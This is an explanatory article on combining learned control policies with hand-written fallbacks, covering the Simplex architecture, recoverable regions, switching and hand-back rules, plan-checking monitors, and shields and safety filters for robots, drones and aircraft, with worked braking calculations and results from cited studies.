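# When an imperfect hand-written policy should serve as a fallback for a learned one

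## Why a simple hand-written controller is kept beside a learned one

A controller, which machine learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Engineers can write one by hand or train one on a computer. Training usually produces a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and nobody can tell how the policy will behave by reading those numbers. Learned policies often perform better than anything an engineer can write, but hand-written controllers are easier to understand and, in good cases, to prove safe. Many designs therefore use both. The learned policy normally controls the system, and a simpler hand-written controller serves as a fallback. The fallback usually performs worse, and whether to keep it depends on its particular flaws.

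A delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements might have a fast learned driving policy that finds a way around people and bins, and a hand-written controller that can only brake. The robot's state is everything about its situation that matters for what happens next, including its position, its speed and the distance to whatever is nearby. In each state, the policy in charge picks an action, here a speed and a turning rate, which leads to a new state. The braking controller is also a policy, but it picks the same action in every state.

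*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small wheeled research rover that a neural network drove down laboratory corridors. The network takes in three distances, measured ahead and to either side by a lidar (a laser range sensor), and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. A hand-written speed limiter runs beside the network. As an obstacle gets closer, the limiter caps the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person releases it.

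The network learned its behaviour through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Each action receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the return, which is the total reward over a run. Most methods give later rewards somewhat less weight. Every tenth of a second, the rover's reward was the distance it gained towards the goal in that time, in metres, minus 1. Reaching the goal added 300, while a collision subtracted 100 and ended the run. The −1 discourages the rover from standing still to avoid collisions. A 20-metre run at the network's top speed of 1 m/s takes 200 steps and returns 20 − 200 + 300 = 120.

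Crashing after one metre returns 1 − 10 − 100 = −109, while standing still for the full 1,000 steps returns −1,000, so without discounting, a crash scores far better than waiting. Discounting later rewards narrows the gap, and Nesti and colleagues did not tune this reward because they were interested in the safety architecture. A heavier penalty would presumably make crashes rarer, but other gains could still offset it. Return is a performance goal, whereas "never hit anything" is a safety requirement that every state in every run has to meet, and a good average does not make up for one violation. A robot can also meet this requirement and be useless, since a controller that never moves is trivially safe, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*.

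### What it takes to prove a controller safe

Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that a property, such as "the robot never touches an obstacle", holds in every run that a model of the robot and its surroundings allows. Testing covers only the runs somebody tried, so it can find bugs but cannot show that none are left.

A short rule can have a short safety proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a deliberately simplified example in which a car has to stay at a positive position p. Its controller sets the velocity v directly, runs at least once every T seconds, and chooses only velocities for which p + Tv is above zero. If p is positive now, it stays positive until the next decision, because even T full seconds at velocity v do not bring the car to zero. The same argument applies at every later decision,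 so the proof covers every possible trip, however long.

Real robots cannot change speed at once, so their rule needs more terms. Let v be the robot's speed, b the deceleration its brakes can guarantee, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two decisions. In the worst case the robot accelerates for the whole of ε before it starts to brake. It covers εv + Aε²/2 in that time, and because it is now going faster, its braking distance grows by A/b times the same amount. Adding the ordinary braking distance v²/2b gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use for the distance d to a stationary obstacle:

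d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

A software-checked proof shows that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it speeds up only when it would still have room to stop at its next decision, and otherwise brakes. At 1 m/s, with maximum acceleration and braking both 1 m/s² and a decision every 0.05 seconds, the robot needs 0.61 m. Brakes twice as strong cut that to 0.33 m.

A neural network is harder to verify than a simple hand-written controller. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A proof has to cover both cases for every unit, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification programs can rule out most of these in bulk, but not always fast enough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a standard benchmark of 45 networks that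 give turn advice to aircraft on collision courses. Each has 300 units, five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The 2026 competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, but the properties to prove there concern changes to the pixels of selected images. "Never hit anything" is harder to prove because it has to hold in every state the system can reach. The closest benchmark to this has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems with two to six state variables. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. For the very large general-purpose models now going into vehicles and robots, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, advise against trying to prove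 the whole model correct. They would focus instead on parts with precise specifications, including a safe controller that gives up capability so that engineers can analyse it.

Prebet and colleagues examined both kinds of controller on one task, driving in a single highway lane with cars ahead or behind. They proved that a hand-written rule avoids collisions on trips of any length. They then used the conditions from that proof to search two trained networks for unsafe actions, and found many. So it is sometimes possible to verify a network, but doing so may reveal faults instead of proving it safe.

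Every such proof is about a model that somebody has to supply. The highway proof assumes that no car reverses or exceeds a top speed, that the brakes always deliver at least a stated deceleration, and that the controller reacts within a stated time. On ice the brakes may not reach that deceleration, in which case the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car. Prebet and colleagues also found that the simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification of the task, which they regard as a serious obstacle to safe networks.

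The other standing assumption is that sensing is correct, or at least that its error is known. If the robot's measured position may be off by up to some distance, Mitsch and colleagues add that distance to the margin. This addition doesn't account for an obstacle that the sensor misses altogether. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail along with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera stream or map. The corridor rover faces some of this risk because its network and speed limiter both use the same lidar.

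Many fallbacks have no proof of safety. Nesti and colleagues set their rover's safety zones by experiment because its wheels slid on the corridor floor. They drove it towards a wall at close to its maximum speed of about 3 m/s and confirmed that it stopped in time, which is decent evidence for that rover on that floor. They made the side zones narrower because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide, and they relied on the network's top speed of 1 m/s to make this safe.

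One of the main attractions of this design is that engineers can retrain or replace the learned policy without redoing the safety argument, as long as that argument rests only on the fallback and the check that calls it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this "separation" and argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks it. The rover's side zones are a small example of how separation can be lost, because a faster network would require a new check.

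### Three ways for a fallback to be imperfect

Suppose the delivery robot has both policies and a monitor, which decides at each moment whether the learned policy may act. An intervention is any moment when the safety machinery replaces, blocks or alters the learned policy's action. This setup is meant to provide a floor, a minimum level of safety or performance that the combined system keeps under stated assumptions. How good a floor the fallback can provide depends on what kind of flaws it has.

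The fallback may be safe but slow or wasteful. The braking controller fits this description wherever the robot has room to stop and a stationary robot harms nobody. Each intervention delays the robot, and on the rover it also takes up a person's time. Some interventions will be false alarms, meaning that the learned policy would have stayed safe. Many monitors check whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the proposed action, and intervene if it could not, even when the learned policy was about to steer clear of danger. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this test as a common source of false alarms. Since a fallback of this sort does keep the system safe, the decision to use it depends mostly on whether the accidents it prevents are worth the lost deliveries. A controller that is very bad at the task can still be a good fallback if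 the monitor seldom calls it.

A hand-written controller may be a safe fallback only from some states. A robot braking from 1 m/s at 1 m/s² takes half a metre to stop, so it will hit an obstacle 40 cm ahead. The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe from then on. Kim and colleagues define this region precisely using a time limit. From any state in the region, the fallback must avoid all unsafe states until the limit and by then bring the system into a set of safe states that it never leaves under the fallback. For the braking robot, that set consists of the states in which it is standing still, clear of obstacles.

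Nesti and colleagues faced the same problem in a second experiment, in which a motor keeps a pendulum upright. The fallback multiplies four state variables by four fixed numbers, while the learned network has 769 parameters. The fallback cannot recover the pendulum if it is pushed too far. They therefore estimated the region of states from which the fallback can recover, and their monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the pendulum leaves that region. They sampled the region's edge while varying the physical model by 5% and found no state wrongly marked as recoverable, though they note that sampling cannot guarantee that none exist.

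For such a fallback, the monitor that decides when to switch matters at least as much as the controller. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) states that switching to a backup requires a recoverable state and an effective controller. If the controller can recover from only a small set of states, a fallback is still possible, but the monitor must switch early, which leaves the learned policy less room to act and probably causes more false alarms. If the boundary of that set is unknown, the fallback cannot guarantee a minimum level of performance.

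The fallback may be wrong in some situations. For example, braking is wrong on a level crossing when a train is coming. A proof does not rule this out if the property it proves is too weak. Mitsch and colleagues prove one property, passive safety, that requires only that the robot is at rest whenever a collision happens. A robot can satisfy this and still stop where an oncoming vehicle can no longer avoid it, so they also prove a stricter property that requires the robot to leave other vehicles room to stop.

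A fallback that is wrong in this way can cause accidents that the learned policy would have avoided, and adding it may make the system less safe. Its average performance is a poor guide to that risk, because it acts only when the monitor triggers it. The risk depends on how each policy would do from the states in which the handover happens. If braking is the better choice in most of those states, the fallback may still be worth keeping, preferably with a further rule for crossings.

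The same braking controller has served as an example of all three imperfections. Which of them applies depends on the setting as well as the controller, so it can change when the robot moves from a corridor to a street.

### Four ways to combine the two policies

Taking over is only one use for a hand-written controller. The table lists the four main arrangements and what each can guarantee.

| Arrangement | Part played by the hand-written controller | Guarantee |
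|---|---|---|
| Take over (the Simplex architecture) | Drives alone once the monitor has switched to it | The system stays safe, if the switch comes while the state is still recoverable and the model and sensing are right |
| Block or correct single actions (shields and safety filters) | Often supplies the escape manoeuvre used to judge each action | No action that breaks the safety rule gets through, if the model and sensing are right |
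| Supply a starting point (a residual, which is a learned correction added to the controller's output) | Provides the action that the correction adjusts | None by itself; a limit on the size of the correction bounds how far the action can stray |
| Set a minimum to be matched (safe policy improvement from recorded data) | Serves as the baseline policy, whose performance the new policy has to match or exceed | With high probability, average performance about as good as the baseline's or better, if the data suffice |

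The designs in the top two rows separate what Zheng and colleagues call capability from authority. The learned policy proposes actions, and a check controls whether they reach the motors. Only these two designs can enforce a requirement like "never hit anything" while the robot is running. A policy that matches the baseline's average return may still crash where the baseline would not, if it makes up the loss elsewhere.

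## Switching to a verified controller: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts: a learned policy, a verified fallback and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers often call the learned policy the advanced controller and the fallback the baseline controller. The advanced controller can be any controller that performs well but that nobody has been able to verify, whether or not it is learned.

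*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a control cycle in which the monitor reads the current state and both controllers compute an action. The monitor then uses a model to predict every state the system could be in at the end of the cycle if it took the learned policy's action. If all of those states lie in the fallback's recoverable region, the learned policy's action goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback's action does.

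If the system starts inside the region, it stays there. A learned action is executed only if it keeps the system inside, and the fallback's actions never take it outside, so the system is still inside when the next cycle begins. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned policy works, so it holds even if that policy is badly trained or hostile.

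Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to upgrade software. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and two colleagues describe it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running. They demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998), the same four engineers credit the technology to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

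One of the four, Lui Sha, made the general case in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides summarise his argument. Dividing development effort among several versions of a program can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters more. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

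### The recoverable region and the switching rule

Maderbacher and colleagues define the recoverable region without the time limit that Kim and colleagues use. The region contains no unsafe state, and a system that starts anywhere in it and runs under the fallback never leaves it.

For a robot whose fallback only brakes, the region is the set of states where the obstacle is further away than the braking distance. The monitor has to switch to the fallback as soon as one more cycle under the worst possible learned action could take the robot outside this region. If it waited until the robot reached the edge, the learned policy could carry the robot over it before the next check.

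For example, a delivery robot might be travelling along a road at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 5 m/s², it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The worst action the learned policy could take is full acceleration. In one cycle the robot would cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m and reach 10.2 m/s, and it would then need 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.4 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at about 11.4 m from the obstacle. The condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots gives the same distance.

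If the fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², perhaps to protect fragile parcels, stopping from 10.2 m/s takes 20.8 m. The worst cycle is unchanged and adds about 1 m, so the switch comes at about 21.8 m.

The gentler fallback reduces performance even if it never acts. With an obstacle 11.4 m ahead, the monitor lets the robot with the stronger fallback travel at 10 m/s, but it limits the other robot to about 7.1 m/s. A learned policy that wasn't trained to stay within this limit triggers interventions, while one that never triggers the monitor must already be driving that slowly. Counting interventions can therefore understate how much a weak fallback reduces performance.

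The rule so far assumes the learned policy may take the worst possible action. A monitor that checks the proposed action can be less strict. If the learned policy is braking at 5 m/s², it can safely stay in control until the obstacle is 10 m away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes both kinds of check. The one that needs less computation shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one cycle, then checks only whether the current state is inside the smaller region. The more exact one simulates the proposed action for one cycle, or computes the set of possible next states if the model includes uncertainty.

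### Handing control back, and retraining

In the original design, the advanced controller stays off after a switch until a person turns it back on. This works for a software upgrade, where a switch probably means that the new program has a bug. But with a learned policy, one bad action in an unusual spot would leave the delivery robot on its fallback for the rest of the day, so Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control to the advanced controller.

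The rule for returning control to the learned policy has to be stricter than the rule for letting it keep control. Otherwise the learned policy regains control at the edge of the recoverable region and loses it a cycle later. Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. At top speed, the rover is in the recoverable region if its nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 m, which allows for braking, a 0.2 m safety distance and a small sensing margin. The learned policy regains control only at 0.81 m, which rules out another switch for the next four cycles.

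A rover that has braked in front of an obstacle will usually be closer than 0.81 m to it, and will stay there if it can only brake. The fallback in this experiment therefore stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it slowly away until it meets the condition. Keeping the robot safe was enough when a person was going to restart it, but for automatic recovery the fallback must also bring it to a state that meets the condition.

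Another option is to simulate the learned policy from the current state and return control to it if it would not trigger the monitor within a set number of cycles. In tests on a real pendulum, Nesti and colleagues used an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. Their fallback returns control only when the index is below 0.1. A poor threshold wastes time but doesn't endanger the system, because the monitor keeps checking every learned action. Phan and colleagues found that the exact setting made little difference.

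Handing control back makes more sense if the learned policy is less likely to repeat its mistake. While the fallback drives the rover, Phan and colleagues keep the learned policy running in the background. At each step they simulate the action it chooses and use the result for further reinforcement learning, so the policy can train on dangerous actions without the rover carrying them out. An action that would have left the recoverable region scores −20,000, and reaching the target scores 10,000.

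Over 10,000 simulated runs, the monitor switched to the fallback in 456. The fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps, and each step produced one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned policy on its own from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from situations the rover actually got into. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller in a new setting. The rover also still needs its monitor, because the retrained policy sometimes proposes unrecoverable actions.

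Their second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood glucose, and the controller can't take a dose back, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. A state is recoverable if glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the learned policy, and 250 of the first 400 runs triggered the monitor, but none of the remaining 9,600 did. When the original and retrained policies were each tested alone from 1,000 starting states, the original reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

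The guarantee covers only low glucose. If the pump stays off, the patient's glucose will eventually rise too high, so this fallback is acceptable only temporarily, and keeping the patient well also requires handing control back.

### Making the region larger

For most systems, nobody can compute the recoverable region exactly. Verification programs overestimate where the fallback might take the system, so they can prove only part of the region safe, and the monitor raises false alarms in the rest. Where they can't prove even part of it safe, the monitor may have to rely on learned estimates of risk. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that many papers on Simplex assume a correct fallback, and that all the safety guarantees are lost if this assumption is wrong.

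Their own method starts with a small proven region and extends it during operation. When the learned policy proposes an action that would take the system outside the region, the program tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from there. If it succeeds, it adds the new states to the region and allows the action. In a toy example, a value x has to stay between −3 and 8, and the initial proof covers −1 to 2. The learned policy proposes moving x to 4. The program proves that the fallback could recover from there and extends the region to 4.

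The proof fails at x = 6 because the fallback has no instruction to turn back there, so x would rise past the limit. The program then tries to repair the fallback by searching for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the proven region, here "down" twice. It verifies the sequence and adds it to the fallback's rules. One more repair extends the region to 8. Repairs never change what the fallback does in states already proved safe, so the earlier proofs still hold.

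Maderbacher and colleagues tested this with a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The fallback steers to the middle of the road and stops. The program did most of its new proofs in the first lap, and after a few laps the number of new proofs settled at around 40 per lap. Each proof took less than a second on a desktop computer, compared with about 10 milliseconds for an ordinary check. If that is too slow, the fallback can drive while the program finishes the proof in the background.

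The program checks a block of states around the one it needs, so it doesn't have to prove states one at a time. Larger blocks require fewer proofs but fail more often, since a single bad state makes the whole block fail. Over 7.5 laps, making the blocks four times as wide cut extensions from 2,945 to 803 and raised fallback interventions from 123 to 268.

Repair took far longer. Ten laps with a fallback that initially could only stop near the centre line took 4 hours of computation at Spielberg and 18 at Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing the repair in a simulator before deployment.

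Extending the region can remove only false alarms. In another of their experiments, a controller kept pouring water into a pair of connected tanks at a high rate. New proofs soon stopped coming, but the fallback still had to keep closing the valve because the tanks really were about to overflow.

Engineers can also enlarge the region by writing more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a parcel delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. It verifies two settings of the same path-following controller. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The monitor accepts a learned action if either fallback could rescue the robot afterwards. During a recovery, it can start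 with the slow fallback and switch to the fast one once the robot is inside the fast one's region.

Their simulations reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds to force a switch, 1,000 times for each arrangement. On average, the monitor switched when the robot was 0.392 m from the path with only the fast fallback, 0.406 m with only the slow one and 0.439 m with both. Recovery took an average of 2.3 seconds with the fast fallback, 2.8 with the slow one and 2.5 with both. The extra distance is modest, but it shows the same effect as the braking example, where a smaller region forces an earlier switch.

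Jäger and colleagues made the monitor less restrictive by using information about the path ahead. Whether a fallback can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate region of recoverable states for each range of curvature. This was done in advance and took about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the regions for the upcoming bends, so the limits needed for a hairpin don't apply on a gentle stretch.

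### Checking a plan instead of proving the fallback

All of these versions require a proof that the fallback is safe from every state in some region. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so the fallback can be a neural network and can make mistakes. (CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are machines controlled by software.)

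The monitor always stores a backup plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. In each cycle, the learned policy proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a plan meant to bring the system to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one and sends its first command to the motors. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and sends the next command from the stored plan.

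The system stays safe as long as it begins with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. The remainder of a safe plan is itself a safe plan, so the system always has one to fall back on. Safety holds even with a bad fallback, but its plans fail the check more often, so the learned policy loses control when it doesn't need to. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned policy always stays in control if every command it issues is recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

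A finite check can guarantee permanent safety only if the plan ends in behavior the system can safely continue indefinitely. For a car, this might be standing still at the roadside. Aircraft can't stop in flight, so the simulated F-16s in one of the case studies had to end on straight, diverging courses.

The main controller in that study flew every aircraft straight across a circle, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The fallback was a set of neural networks that give turn advice and were designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two aircraft pass within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours that kept them 5,342 feet apart, compared with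 1,600 feet under Black-Box Simplex. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

A margin of half a foot is enough when the monitor's model and the simulated world are identical. With real aircraft, the 1,500-foot limit itself would have to allow for any error. The simulation could also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another would get only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, so a real version would probably need faster or parallel simulation.

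The second case study used robots that start around a circle and have to swap sides. Both controllers choose actions by solving optimisation problems. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed, so the monitor rejected it and used the stored plan. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, and all the robots still arrived without a collision.

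That single run was a poor guide to performance. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, repeated each test 20 times. With 12 robots, on average only 8% reached their destinations or got close, and with 13 or more none did. The robots do not collide, but the fallback's plans push them all outwards. Once they have spread out, the main controller sends them back in, another conflict arises, and the cycle repeats.

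Performance suffered because one conflict between two robots made every robot switch. Sheikhi and colleagues changed the monitor to replace one robot's plan at a time, checking after each replacement and stopping once the combined plan is safe. In the worst case it replaces every robot's plan, so safety is unaffected. Success rose to 99% with 12 robots and 94% with 13, and was 59% with 16. Both versions used the same controllers, so most of the lost performance had come from switching more robots than necessary.

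### When the model, the sensing or the timing is wrong

The braking calculation depends heavily on the model. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot brakes at 2.5 m/s² while the monitor still assumes 5 m/s². The monitor lets the learned policy accelerate for one more cycle at 11.4 m from the obstacle, and the fallback then brakes as hard as it can. The robot hits the obstacle at about 7.2 m/s, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

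Jäger and colleagues measured this kind of error on their delivery robot. In the idealised simulation, looking one 0.05-second cycle ahead kept the robot within 0.98 m of its path, just inside the 1 m limit. The model ignores wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. On the real robot, again with deliberately reversed steering, every arrangement broke the limit under the same rule, and in the worst case the robot ended up 11.44 m from its path.

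They then had the monitor look further ahead. With a look-ahead of five cycles, the robot still broke the limit. With ten, it stayed within 1 m when it had a single fallback, but reached 1.11 m when it had both, because the monitor sometimes switched straight to the fast one. With 15 cycles, or 0.75 seconds, no deviation exceeded 0.69 m. That is good evidence for this robot on these tracks, but the safety margin now comes from testing rather than the proof. In three runs on an urban test track with a neural network controlling the robot and a look-ahead of 12 cycles, the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path.

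Hardware can also change after engineers finish their proof. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure may alter how the system responds, so that a Simplex design made for the intact system no longer works. They propose a version meant to handle software and physical failures together.

The proofs usually assume that the monitor has access to the full state. Phan and colleagues' rover has 32 distance sensors with gaps between them, and its guarantee requires that no obstacle sticks out more than 1 cm into a gap, which a thin pole could violate. Jäger and colleagues' monitor has to estimate from nearby waypoints how sharply the path bends. Using few waypoints makes the estimate noisy and causes false alarms, while using many smooths out sharp bends and can hide a real danger. Jäger and colleagues used many on the real robot to avoid false alarms.

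If engineers can bound the sensing error, the monitor can check every state the system might be in. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and the calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The set of possible states grows the further ahead the plan goes, so the monitor intervenes earlier when uncertainty is greater.

The switching rule depends directly on cycle time. If a cycle takes 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, a robot moving at 10 m/s needs 12.9 m instead of 11.4 m. The monitor's calculations can be quick. Jäger and colleagues recorded 81,749 decisions, which took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, with 50 milliseconds available. The worst-case run time of a learned policy is harder to determine because the software that runs it is designed for good average speed and doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

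Nesti and colleagues deal with this by running the network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip. The monitor switches to the fallback if the network's latest output is stale. The separation also protects the fallback if the network's virtual machine crashes or an attacker gets into it. On the pendulum, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

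With so little time to spare, they left out the one-cycle prediction and checked only the current state. They accept that a single bad command could then push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts. This never happened in their experiments, probably because they estimated the region cautiously.

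## Blocking or correcting single actions: shields and safety filters

In the Simplex architecture, the fallback usually stays in control for a while after a switch. A shield or safety filter changes one action at a time, and the learned policy chooses again at the next step. Shields suit systems with a short list of possible actions, such as "north" or "brake". Safety filters serve the same purpose when the action is a number, such as a speed or a steering angle.

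### How a program computes a shield

Engineers can build a shield without writing a complete fallback policy. They supply a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, and a program works out which actions are safe in each state of the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, describes the procedure.

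The program first turns the rule into an automaton, a small set of states with instructions for moving between them as events happen. Suppose a delivery robot must wait at the kerb for two steps before it enters a road. The automaton needs four states: waited zero steps, waited one step, waited two steps, and rule broken. It records how long the robot has waited, which the robot's position alone doesn't show.

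Next, the program pairs every state of the model with every state of the automaton. For example, "at the kerb, having waited one step" becomes one combined state. The rule then becomes a list of combined states that the robot must never enter.

The last step treats safety as a game. The robot picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks the worst outcome the model permits, such as a gust of wind or a careless move by another vehicle. The program first marks all the unsafe states. It then marks every state in which the opponent can move the robot to a marked state whatever action the robot picks, and repeats this until it finds no more. In the review's example, a drone flies over a grid in a southwest wind. In one cell it can go north or east, but either way the wind may carry it into a building, so the program marks that cell even though the drone is still undamaged there.

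The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, because otherwise the program would have marked it. If the model is correct, a robot that starts in the winning region can therefore stay there forever.

The winning region is like the recoverable region of a Simplex fallback, except that it includes every state from which some way of acting keeps the robot safe, not just those from which the fallback controller does. If both use the same model, a shield can therefore allow everything that a Simplex monitor would allow, and sometimes more.

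Engineers first used shields on software that reacts continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied them to reinforcement learning. In all their tests, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones. Alshiekh and colleagues saw the need for an approximate model as the method's main downside.

A person can read and check the rule and the model, but the finished shield is usually a large lookup table. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) find such tables almost as hard to understand as a neural network, so they add small decision trees that explain the entries. In their driving example, one tree shows that some actions are unsafe when an object is 3 to 10 metres away, and a more detailed tree shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres.

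### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

A shield can give the learned policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the choice among safe actions stays with the policy that was trained for the task. This is easy to set up with some popular training algorithms, which have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but it can be difficult with others.

Alternatively, the shield can let the policy choose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. This works with almost any policy, but the shield needs a way to pick the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using an action similar to the original, or the policy's second choice. Replacing actions can also slow learning, particularly if training credits the reward to the action that the shield discarded.

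Many learned policies choose actions at random, giving each a probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) removes the forbidden actions from such a policy and scales up the other probabilities proportionally to total 100%. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.) If a policy would accelerate with probability 60%, turn left with 30% and brake with 10%, and the shield forbids accelerating, the policy turns left with probability 75% and brakes with 25%.

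A shield can substitute any allowed action, so it doesn't need a hand-written policy. The exception is a state with no safe action, which the robot might reach because of a gust that the model left out. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the shield will then execute a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or pick the least risky action. A fixed action is a very simple hand-written fallback and can have the same flaws as any other.

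### Allowing a little risk

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely. In a gusty city, this might keep a drone on the ground. In 2020, Jansen and colleagues introduced probabilistic shields, which permit some risk. For each action, the program calculates the chance of staying safe, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. The calculation usually covers a set number of steps, because even a tiny risk, repeated forever, makes an accident almost certain.

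Suppose three actions are safe with probability 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, and the shield requires an action's probability of being safe to be at least 95% of the highest one. The cutoff is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the shield allows the actions at 0.99 and 0.98 and blocks the one at 0.80. If engineers lower the requirement to 80%, the cutoff falls to 0.792 and all three pass. At 99.5%, the cutoff is about 0.985 and only the safest action passes.

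The shield's strictness depends heavily on whether the percentage applies to the chance of safety or to the risk. Heck and colleagues apply it to the risk, so an action passes if 95% of its risk is no greater than the lowest risk available. If three actions have risks of 1%, 2% and 20%, only the safest passes, because 95% of 2% is 1.9%, which is more than the lowest risk of 1%. Engineers would have to lower the setting to 50% to allow the 2% action. If some action has no risk, this version blocks every action that has any risk, unless the setting is zero. That happened in all of their test models.

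A fixed limit on risk is simpler. With a limit of 5%, the actions with risks of 1% and 2% pass. With a limit of 0.5%, none of the three passes, so the shield has to use its emergency action.

Könighofer and colleagues tested three such limits on a simulated delivery drone. On each move, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route past the buildings. With a limit of 3% or 5%, it still flew between them but kept slightly further away. With a limit of 0%, it took a long detour around a building and earned a lower reward. If the gap had been the only way through, the 0% limit would have prevented the delivery.

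A strict shield can also block nearly all of a policy's actions. One of Heck and colleagues' models is a slippery corridor with a pit, in which a policy trained only for reward falls into the pit with probability 12.5%. An absolute shield allowed 2% of that policy's actions.

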